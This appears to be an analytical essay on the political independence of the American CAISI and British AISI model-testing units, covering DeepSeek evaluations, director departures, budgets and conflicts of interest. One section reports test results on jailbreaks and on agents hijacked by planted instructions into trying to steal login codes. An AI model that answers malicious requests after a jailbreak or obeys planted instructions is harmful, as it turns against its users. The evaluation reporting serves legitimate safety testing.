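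The US AI Safety Institute's new name, announced in June 2025, dropped the word "safety". Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a draft press release that kept the word and listed largely the same duties. CIO Dive reported that trade groups welcomed the final version. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

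The current mission statement partly supports both Carvao and those who thought little had changed. The government kept the testing of models for dangerous capabilities but added other tasks. According to NIST, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is to look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, but has no matching instruction for American ones. It is also to guard against foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

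CAISI's task of testing American models conflicts with its task of resisting foreign regulation. If it published evidence that an American model was dangerous, it would give foreign governments an argument for that regulation. The mandate gives staff no reason to ignore this when they design a test, though they may do so anyway.

The government's priorities have also shaped the agreements under which companies let CAISI test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. The unit's latest name also came from a presidential order. In September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells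 federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### An order to test Chinese models

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* lists other tasks for CAISI, including evaluations of biological risks and of weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

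The plan left political bias in American models to procurement officials, telling federal agencies to buy only from developers whose systems were free from "top-down ideological bias". It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Five months after a British minister had removed bias from AISI's remit, the American government told CAISI to test for political bias, but only in Chinese models.

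CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), some of them private. The figures below come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Hijacking means planting instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task.

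| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (V3.1) | 63 to 67% |
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Hijacked agent tried to steal login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Answers matching misleading party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2 to 3% |
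| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2 to 3% |

CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

The announcement placed a political statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick between a short summary of the results and the detailed findings. Lutnick credited Trump's plan for an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

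### The second DeepSeek evaluation

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was much drier. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini. These are the scores of the three strongest models:

| Field and benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
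| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI then reduced each model's results to one number, using a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, weighting the five fields equally. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given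 task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. But CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare, which did not support the commerce secretary's message from the year before.

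### Errors of measurement

Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who follow open models in the newsletter Interconnects, made the main technical complaint about CAISI's 2025 report. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025), they found that most of the scores they checked were close to DeepSeek's own, but that the SWE-bench Verified score was far too low. They blamed a weak harness, the software that lets a model read files and run code during a test. CAISI concedes in later reports that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budgets.

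However, the error seems to have lowered both models' scores. DeepSeek had reported 66% for V3.1 and OpenAI about 75% for GPT-5, and CAISI's score for each was 11 or 12 points lower. The report therefore understated the absolute performance of DeepSeek's model but barely changed its gap with GPT-5, so political pressure is a poor explanation for the error.

Download totals also depend on what is counted. Lambert and Brand got very different totals after removing older kinds of model and implausible daily spikes. They wrote that OpenAI came first in CAISI's count because CAISI had included GPT-2, a model from 2019.

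The eight-month lag has held up fairly well. The research group Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Some disagreement is unavoidable because models rarely have equal scores. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can compare the trailing model with the leading model that scores just above it, with the one just below it, or with a smooth line through all the leaders' scores, and each method gives a different lag.

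The trend is more doubtful. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one.

### Choices of comparison and wording

A well-run test can still mislead if the choice of models favors one side. In 2025 CAISI compared the best American model with the best Chinese one, which is fair if the question is who leads. But people who want a model they can download and run would care more about gpt-oss, the only American model of that kind in the test. In a December 2025 report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published scores that put DeepSeek V3.1 ahead of gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks and behind on the two hacking tests. It is hard to conclude from those scores that "American AI dominates."

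The mix of fields matters in the same way. In the 2026 results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks, but lost clearly in hacking and abstract reasoning. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, which rules out cherry-picking, but somebody still decided that hacking should count for as much as mathematics. That choice is sensible for a unit concerned with national security, though a different one would have produced a different lag.

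CAISI's account of what DeepSeek claimed is less defensible. CAISI wrote that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, which made its own estimate of an eight-month lag look like a correction. But DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of about three to six months in its technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted. CAISI had read the company's benchmark table but left out the company's more modest conclusion.

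The 2025 cost comparison drew a similar complaint. DeepSeek had just released newer models and cut its prices by more than half, according to MEXC's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*. The finding was out of date almost immediately, but this is weak evidence of bias because an evaluation that takes weeks will always miss the latest release. CAISI explained how it chose the American model for the V4 Pro cost comparison.

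The harshest critic was Eric Hartford, who develops uncensored open models and so has a stake in the matter. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the 2025 report a "hit piece" and wrongly claimed that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, when the test included gpt-oss. Hartford also objected that outsiders can't reproduce private benchmarks. That is a real drawback, but developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, and V4 Pro did worse on such questions than on many public ones.

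Two of Hartford's points are stronger. The first is that using DeepSeek's app sends data to China, whereas running the downloaded model on one's own computer does not, and a general warning against "foreign AI" blurs the two. CAISI had tested copies on its own machines, so the confusion was more in the warning than in the experiment. The second is that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. It asked them the same questions, but those were built around Chinese Communist Party narratives and cannot detect a slant towards Washington. The results support the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's line more often, but they cannot show that American models are neutral.

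CAISI's later work suggests that its staff could report unwelcome results. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged the Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with the developer's own prompt, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%, and printed the developer's claims beside its own findings. The model did worse on safeguards, answering sensitive biological questions far more often than American models.

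### Where direction becomes interference

There are good reasons for elected ministers to set a unit's priorities. Unlike scientists, they answer to voters for the dangers they neglect. Researchers left to themselves may also prefer the questions that interest their field. AISI, for example, had no team on crimes such as fraud, which already have many victims, until a minister gave it one.

National audit offices have had to reconcile independence with outside direction on what to examine. INTOSAI's declaration says that they should choose their own audits, but in practice their choice is limited. Britain's National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the audit office complete discretion over whether and how to examine a department's spending. The head must consider proposals from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee but need not adopt them, and may not question the merits of the government's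 policy objectives. The American Government Accountability Office has less control over its programme, since most of its work is requested or mandated by Congress. Its reports are still credible, partly because the requests come from the legislature and the audits mostly concern the executive, and partly because the office designs the studies and writes the conclusions itself.

By these standards, Kyle's decision to exclude bias was ordinary ministerial direction. He announced it in public and told Parliament, so anyone who disagreed could object or ask another body to do the work. The order to examine Chinese models was legitimate for the same reasons, although it came closer to being improper because it named the fault to look for as well as the country. Lutnick was entitled to his opinion of foreign AI, but the department put it in a scientific agency's announcement, ahead of the detailed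 findings, which made it harder for readers to tell his conclusion from the testers'.

Direction becomes interference when an official vetoes a comparison because of how it might turn out, or stops a test after seeing early results. An audit office has some protection because it can examine subjects the government would rather avoid. AISI and CAISI have no such legal right, and neither publishes a list of tests that its staff proposed but did not run. No public evidence suggests a veto in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation. The V4 Pro report is harder to judge because it contains no findings on censorship, the subject the Action Plan had singled out for Chinese models.

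## Who can dismiss the head and cut the budget

A minister who can dismiss a unit's head and cut its budget may never need to veto a test, because the head knows which findings would be unwelcome and can avoid them without being asked. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in the 1930s as the rule of anticipated reactions. Such influence is hard to detect, since years without open conflict could mean either that the head is independent or that the head has been avoiding anything the minister would object to.

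Suppose the head of a unit believes that publishing an awkward finding would raise the risk of losing the job that year from 5% to 25%. The head could remove most of the added risk by softening the summary or delaying publication by three months, and could easily justify either on other grounds. Journalists and legislators would find no evidence of interference by the minister, because the minister would not have done anything.

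Cutting a unit's budget weakens it more slowly than dismissing its head, and draws less attention because a minister can present the cut as a saving. At first, the unit can usually just run fewer tests. Even the threat of a cut can do damage. Fortune (2025) reported in February that planned layoffs of federal employees on probation might destroy the American unit, where most staff were on probation. The unit survived, but any employee with an offer from an AI company had a new reason to accept it.

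### CAISI's heads since 2024

CAISI's director has no fixed term and does not need Senate approval. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI*.

| Period | Head | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Left 16 days after President Trump took office |
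| February 2025 to April 2026 | Apparently no permanent director | |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Out after four days |
| Late April to 20 July 2026 | Chris Fall | Resigned |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | Still acting in November |

Kelly had negotiated the first agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). The long gap after she left attracted little attention. A March 2026 presentation introducing CAISI named its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, but no director (NIST, 2026). NIST itself had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, who took over in January 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Craig Burkhardt*). Raman became NIST's permanent director only on 30 June 2026.

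### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Burns to lead CAISI. Burns, a researcher, had worked at OpenAI and, from December 2024, at Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

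According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Transformer wrote that the White House stepped in four days into Burns's tenure, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

The department gave a different account, saying that it selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in the "onboarding process", according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The article first said that Burns would leave CAISI, but the outlet later removed that line.

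These accounts conflict mainly over whether Burns had started the job. The department's statement gave no reason for the change and did not address the reason reported in the press, so that reason is the best explanation available. It has nothing to do with any finding, since a director could hardly have produced one in four days.

There are reasonable arguments against appointing someone who has just left a company that CAISI tests, although the more usual remedy would be to keep that person away from the company's models. But the reported objection was to Anthropic in particular, and CAISI has to test Anthropic's models. A director who has seen a predecessor lose the job over a link to Anthropic might reasonably worry about how a favourable report on those models would look.

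### The resignation of Chris Fall

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later worked for almost four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He came to CAISI from a post as senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director, NIST Chief Raman to*). The Commerce Department had therefore replaced an outsider with somebody its leaders already knew.

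Fall held the post for three months. During that time the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, recalled that Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This was awkward for the department, but no published account connects it with Fall's departure. The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July without giving a reason, and a spokesperson for the president declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

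A Commerce official then told reporters that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", according to Axios' *Scoop*, and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In April, however, the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning an interim arrangement. The official's claim may still be true, since a department that had just lost one director in four days had little reason to announce that the next was temporary. But the department would have had equally good reason to make the claim if it had pushed Fall out. Raman had been at NIST for only three weeks, so officials were probably looking for a successor before the resignation became public, which is consistent with either a planned departure or a forced one.

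Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors, and asked for the justification by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). That fairly describes the reports about Burns but goes beyond the evidence about Fall. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight* counted three chiefs lost in about a year, apparently including Kelly, who had left 17 months earlier.

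In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that Raman was still in charge. He also runs all of NIST, and the commerce secretary can end his time at CAISI by naming someone else. CNA reported a plan to move senior staff to the White House, and a permanent director would have had more standing to object to it.

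### How Britain chooses AISI's leaders

British ministers have almost as much freedom, but AISI's leadership has been steadier. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that became AISI. He reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. No law gives Hogarth a fixed term or limits the grounds for removing him, but he was still chair in July 2026, when the third prime minister of his tenure took office.

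AISI's directors are civil servants, whose employment rights make them harder to dismiss than political advisers. A 2010 Act requires the civil service to recruit on merit through open competition, with exceptions. The government can still move a director to another post or fill a vacancy temporarily. Transformer reported that in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, as AISI's interim director.

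Jade Leung's second job, as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, was less secure than a director's because the Prime Minister could end it at any time. An adviser in that position could lose the job over an unwelcome report. But a prime minister who relies on an adviser has reason to avoid falling out with her, so the arrangement may have protected AISI at times.

Leung gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and combined the vice-chair's post with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. When the Cabinet Office announced the change, it did not mention a competition for the vice-chair's post or a length of term. It said the government would appoint another adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course".

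AISI's greater stability is good for its staff and its long projects. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the ministers of three governments may have kept Hogarth on simply because they liked AISI's work.

### The two budgets

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, from a regular appropriation of $10 million and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that is spread over two years. The loan explains why published comparisons with AISI's budget differ. The Associated Press reported that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's.

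Mint reports that AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and received a £240 million grant in 2025. The grant would last between three and four years at that rate, so it probably covers several years and includes the annual budget, in which case adding the two would count the same money twice. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation and just under six times its total with the loan, so both published ratios are about right.

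In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would nearly triple AISI's budget if spent in one year, or increase it by about 60% (£40 million a year) if spread over three.

| Unit and year | Amount | Reported by | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, yearly | $10m | ABC News, Mint | Congress, in annual spending laws |
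| CAISI, 2026 with loan | About $15m | Transformer | Congress for $10m, the executive branch for the loan |
| AISI, 2025 grant | £240m, probably over several years | Mint | The Treasury and ministers, then Parliament |
| AISI, yearly | About £66m | Mint | The same |
| AISI, October 2026 | A further £120m | The Straits Times | The same |

Congress controls most of CAISI's money, but a third of the 2026 total came from a fund that the executive branch runs. Two bills have proposed larger sums. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year, the most that a House spending rule allowed, and an earlier draft of the Great American AI Act included $100 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law, and could provide less.

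AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, but it is no better protected from cuts. The UK Treasury agrees a total budget with each department, and ministers divide it up. Parliament votes on the department's spending as a whole, so ministers can cut AISI's share without a separate vote by MPs.

The British increase shows how a budget can give a unit a motive to exaggerate. The government announced it two days after organisations around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. AISI had good reason for concern that autumn, but outsiders would trust its warnings more easily if its funding did not depend on how ministers reacted to them.

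### Fixed terms for auditors

The heads of the American and British audit offices have the protection that AISI and CAISI lack.

| Post | Term | Who can remove the holder | Who sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI director | None | Commerce secretary or president | Congress, with some executive money |
| AISI chair | None in law | Ministers | Treasury and ministers |
| US Comptroller General | 15 years, once only | Congress, for listed causes | Congress |
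| UK Comptroller and Auditor General | 10 years, once only | The monarch, if both Houses of Parliament ask | The Commons, on the advice of a commission of MPs |

The president appoints the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), with the Senate's consent and after leaders of Congress have suggested names. The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, but Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds such as neglect of duty or permanent disability. In Britain, the prime minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee before proposing a candidate for the equivalent post to the Commons. Both terms are long enough to outlast most governments. Neither is renewable, so the holders do not have to win reappointment.

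This protection limits the powers an official can hold. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The Comptroller General is protected from the president partly because the GAO reports on the departments it audits but cannot give them orders. That limit would be serious for a regulator but much less so for a unit that only tests models.

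Congress can still cut the GAO's budget. In 2025, while the office was investigating whether the administration had unlawfully withheld money, a House committee proposed cutting its budget from $812 million to about $415 million. The Senate disagreed, and the final law kept the budget at $812 million. The Senate could block the cut because both chambers had to agree to it. Ministers could cut AISI's budget without a second body's consent.

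A fixed term can also end with no confirmed successor in place. After a Comptroller General resigned in 2008, an acting head led the GAO for almost three years before the Senate confirmed a replacement. But an acting head of the GAO is still part of the legislative branch, whereas CAISI's acting head works for the department that can replace him.

### Dismissals despite the law

American law also protects many officials inside the executive branch from dismissal, but some of those protections proved weak in 2025. Inspectors general look for waste and misconduct within federal departments. A president may remove them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing changing priorities, without giving Congress the required notice. Eight sued. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that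 the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

Erika McEntarfer's case is closer to CAISI's situation, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which she led as commissioner, measures and publishes but enforces nothing. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for the two previous months by 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed McEntarfer within hours and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The commissioner's term is four years "unless sooner removed", so the law barely limited the president's power to dismiss her. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

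Yet removing the commissioner did not give the White House control of the bureau's numbers. The next monthly report showed that the economy had lost jobs in June. Career staff compile the figures by a published method and release them on dates set in advance, and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly final. CAISI also has capable career staff, but it has no publication schedule that would make a missing report obvious.

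That same month Trump dismissed Susan Monarez, the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, after a clash with the health secretary over vaccine policy. The Senate had confirmed her weeks earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump CDC director ousted less than a month after taking office*. Senate confirmation makes it harder for a president to install a replacement but does not prevent a dismissal.

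Congress has given some officials stronger protection by allowing the president to remove them only for specified failings. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case, concerns whether the Constitution allows this. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without alleging any of the failings listed in the commission's statute. The Court had upheld that statute in a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. In September 2025 it let the dismissal stand while it considered the case, and at the hearing in December most justices sounded sympathetic to the president.

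A law protecting CAISI's director from dismissal would face a problem whether or not the 1935 precedent survived, because that precedent concerned commissions with several members. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court had already held that a president must be free to remove the single head of an agency with significant executive power. The judgment left room for protecting lower officials who have narrow duties and don't make policy. A director who only tests models and reports the results might qualify, but one who could also block a release probably would not.

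### Measuring turnover

Economists faced a similar gap between law and practice when they studied central banks. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, whose index of legal independence turned out to be a poor guide in developing countries, therefore also counted how often governments changed the governor. The turnover rate is the number of changes divided by the number of years:

turnover rate = changes of head ÷ years observed

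Between 1950 and 1989, the turnover rate of central bank governors ranged from 0.03 a year in Iceland, where a governor lasted 33 years on average, to 0.93 in Argentina, where the average was about 13 months. A rate above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 may indicate a lack of independence, because governors then serve for less time than a typical government. A low rate does not prove independence, since an obedient governor may keep the job for decades.

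CAISI lost three directors in the 2.8 years from February 2024 to early December 2026, or about 1.1 a year, which is higher than Argentina's rate. The department says Burns's onboarding was never completed, and without Burns the rate is 0.7. If Fall was only an interim appointment and is also excluded, the rate is 0.35, which is still above the threshold.

But these numbers are very small. If CAISI's true rate were 0.25 departures a year and departures happened at random, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing three or more in this period, a 16% chance of two or more, and a 51% chance of at least one. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether one believes the department about Burns and Fall. Even if all three departures count, the data are compatible with any underlying rate from about 0.2 to 3.1 a year.

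The departures were not independent events either. Fall got the job because Burns lost it, so one hurried decision may explain both. Kelly left after a change of president, when many senior officials leave anyway. Cukierman and Webb later built a separate measure for such cases, the share of political transitions followed within six months by a change of central bank governor. CAISI's score on this measure is 100%, based on a single transition.

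The vacancies are perhaps more informative than the turnover rate, which leaves them out. CAISI seems to have had a permanent director for only about 15 of its first 34 months, and the department did not need to dismiss anyone to keep control during the other 19.

### The case for removability

Many people think that ministers and presidents should be able to dismiss the head of such a unit. Voters can remove a government but not a civil servant, so if the government can't remove the civil servant either, nobody answers to the public for that person's mistakes. James Madison made this argument in the first Congress in 1789, defending a chain of responsibility from the lowest officer through the president to the people. A director with a 15-year term might prove incompetent, too close to the companies, or devoted to a theory of AI risk that the evidence no longer supports. The last is a real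 danger because the field changes so fast.

The argument for letting ministers dismiss an official is strongest when the official makes binding decisions. Someone who can ban a product weighs safety against other goods on the public's behalf, so the public should have some control over that choice. The argument is weaker for someone who reports how often a model completed a cyberattack, because the result doesn't depend on what voters want. Assessment units fall in between, since they also choose which dangers to examine. Ministers don't need the power to dismiss the director over a result in order to direct that choice. They can do so openly, as the British government did when it dropped bias from AISI's work.

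Accountability also depends on the public knowing why an official was dismissed. The law on inspectors general requires the president to send Congress detailed reasons. Trump ignored that requirement in 2025, but a court could at least rule that he had broken the law. When Burns lost the job at CAISI, no law required the department to explain the decision, and it said only that it had gone in a different direction. Voters had to rely on press reports to learn why.

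## Conflicts of interest

Even when no minister interferes, the people who test a model may have personal reasons to be lenient with its developer. They may own shares in the company, have friends there, or hope to work there. This is a conflict of interest even if they behave impeccably, because outsiders who can see that a tester owns shares still cannot see how the tester reached a judgement.

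### The auditors' list of threats

Accountants have long dealt with conflicts of interest, because a company usually chooses and pays the firm that audits it. IESBA, the board that writes the profession's international code of ethics, sorts the threats into five kinds.

| Threat | What may distort the judgement | Example from an AI unit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other personal stake | AISI's chair owned shares in Anthropic when the government chose him |
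| Self-review | Having to judge one's own earlier work | AISI helps developers repair safeguards, then tests the repaired versions |
| Advocacy | Promoting a client's or employer's position | CAISI tests American models and also opposes foreign regulation of them |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship | AISI tests models from companies where its senior staff used to work |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure | The White House reportedly forced out a CAISI director over past work for Anthropic |

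The advocacy threat is milder in Britain. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) renamed AISI in February 2025, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised that the institute would help "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". Findings that lower public confidence are awkward for a unit with that job.

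The GAO's latest revision of the American government's auditing standards, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), contains a similar list of threats to independence. According to GPO's *GAO Releases New Government Auditing Standards for 2024*, these include an auditor's political or ideological biases, and an audit office auditing data it prepared itself. The standards also recognise a structural threat, which comes from an audit body's place inside the government it examines. AISI and CAISI both face this structural threat, which their staff can't remove by selling shares.

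Under the IESBA code, an accountant who finds a threat must ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would still expect sound work. If not, the accountant has to remove the cause, add safeguards that reduce the threat enough, or turn down the job. An AI unit can rarely turn down the job, because few other bodies could do it. The test is also hard to apply in public, because it assumes an outsider who knows all the relevant facts that the accountant knows, and real outsiders know only what a unit discloses about its staff.

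### Ian Hogarth's shares

The best-documented disclosure concerns AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth. When he took the job in June 2023, he had investments in four companies directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he agreed with the department's most senior official.

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, an AI company that officials had not considered in scope. He sold them at their value on the date he became chair, so he couldn't profit from anything that happened to the companies after that, including anything AISI did. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to gain personally from them.

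This is a strong remedy for the shares, but the rest of the arrangement relies more on trust. Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its investment decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope and to give up any direct economic interest in them, except small passive holdings through a collective fund. But a start-up that builds its product on someone else's frontier model may be outside AISI's scope while its value depends heavily on what the next model can do. Hogarth promised not to share inside information with his outside interests, but he would find it hard to ignore that information when considering such a company for Plural.

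DSIT named the companies in which he had to sell his stakes, but not the other holdings that officials judged irrelevant. Outsiders can therefore check how he dealt with the conflicts the department recognised, but not whether it missed any.

AISI appears to publish no comparable register for the researchers who run its tests, although some of them come from the same companies. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which former employees may be unable to sell for years. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and told them they could lose their shares if they refused. It dropped the demand after journalists revealed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. A government tester with such an agreement would have had a direct financial reason not to criticise OpenAI.

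The GAO asks its analysts and auditors to confirm their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. Britain requires less frequent checks for senior advisers. For example, the UK government required Matt Clifford, as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities, to declare his own and his close family's interests, review the declaration annually and correct it at once if anything changed.

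### When recusal is not enough

Clifford's later career raised the question of whether recusal, or stepping aside from decisions that affect one's own interests, is enough to manage a conflict. He had helped found AISI's predecessor and was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the public funder of high-risk science. In late summer 2026 he took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told critics he would recuse himself from anything involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided programme spending.

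In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and asked the AI minister whether any conflict could be too large for recusal to resolve. It is a good question, since much of ARIA's research involves AI and a chair who withdrew from every discussion of it would miss much of ARIA's work.

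Clifford resigned within days, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* reported that he would stay until 6 November at the government's request, with safeguards. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out that the resignation left unexplained how officials had assessed the conflict.

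Clifford also had a connection to AISI that Onwurah's letter did not mention. In January, ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed him as vice chair of AISI's external advisory board. The entry may have been out of date, because it also listed the government adviser's post he had left in 2025. If he was still on the board when Anthropic hired him, his conflict of interest at AISI was more direct than at ARIA, because AISI tests Anthropic's models.

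### Moves between units and companies

UK AISI has recruited from AI companies since its first months. It says it had hired a leader from OpenAI by October 2023 and one from Google DeepMind by February 2024. It advertises these "senior alumni" to applicants as a reason to join.

In America, the most discussed appointment of this kind was that of Paul Christiano, whom the commerce secretary named head of AI safety at the new American unit in April 2024. Christiano had led a safety team at OpenAI and then founded a research group whose testing arm examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic. To take the government post, he left the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's directors. This removed the most obvious tie, but a self-review threat remained because he had helped to invent the method of training models on human feedback. All the leading companies used this method, so assessing their models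 partly meant assessing it. However, Christiano had long written about the method's weaknesses, and press reports of discontent among NIST's staff concerned his links to the effective altruism movement, not any financial interest.

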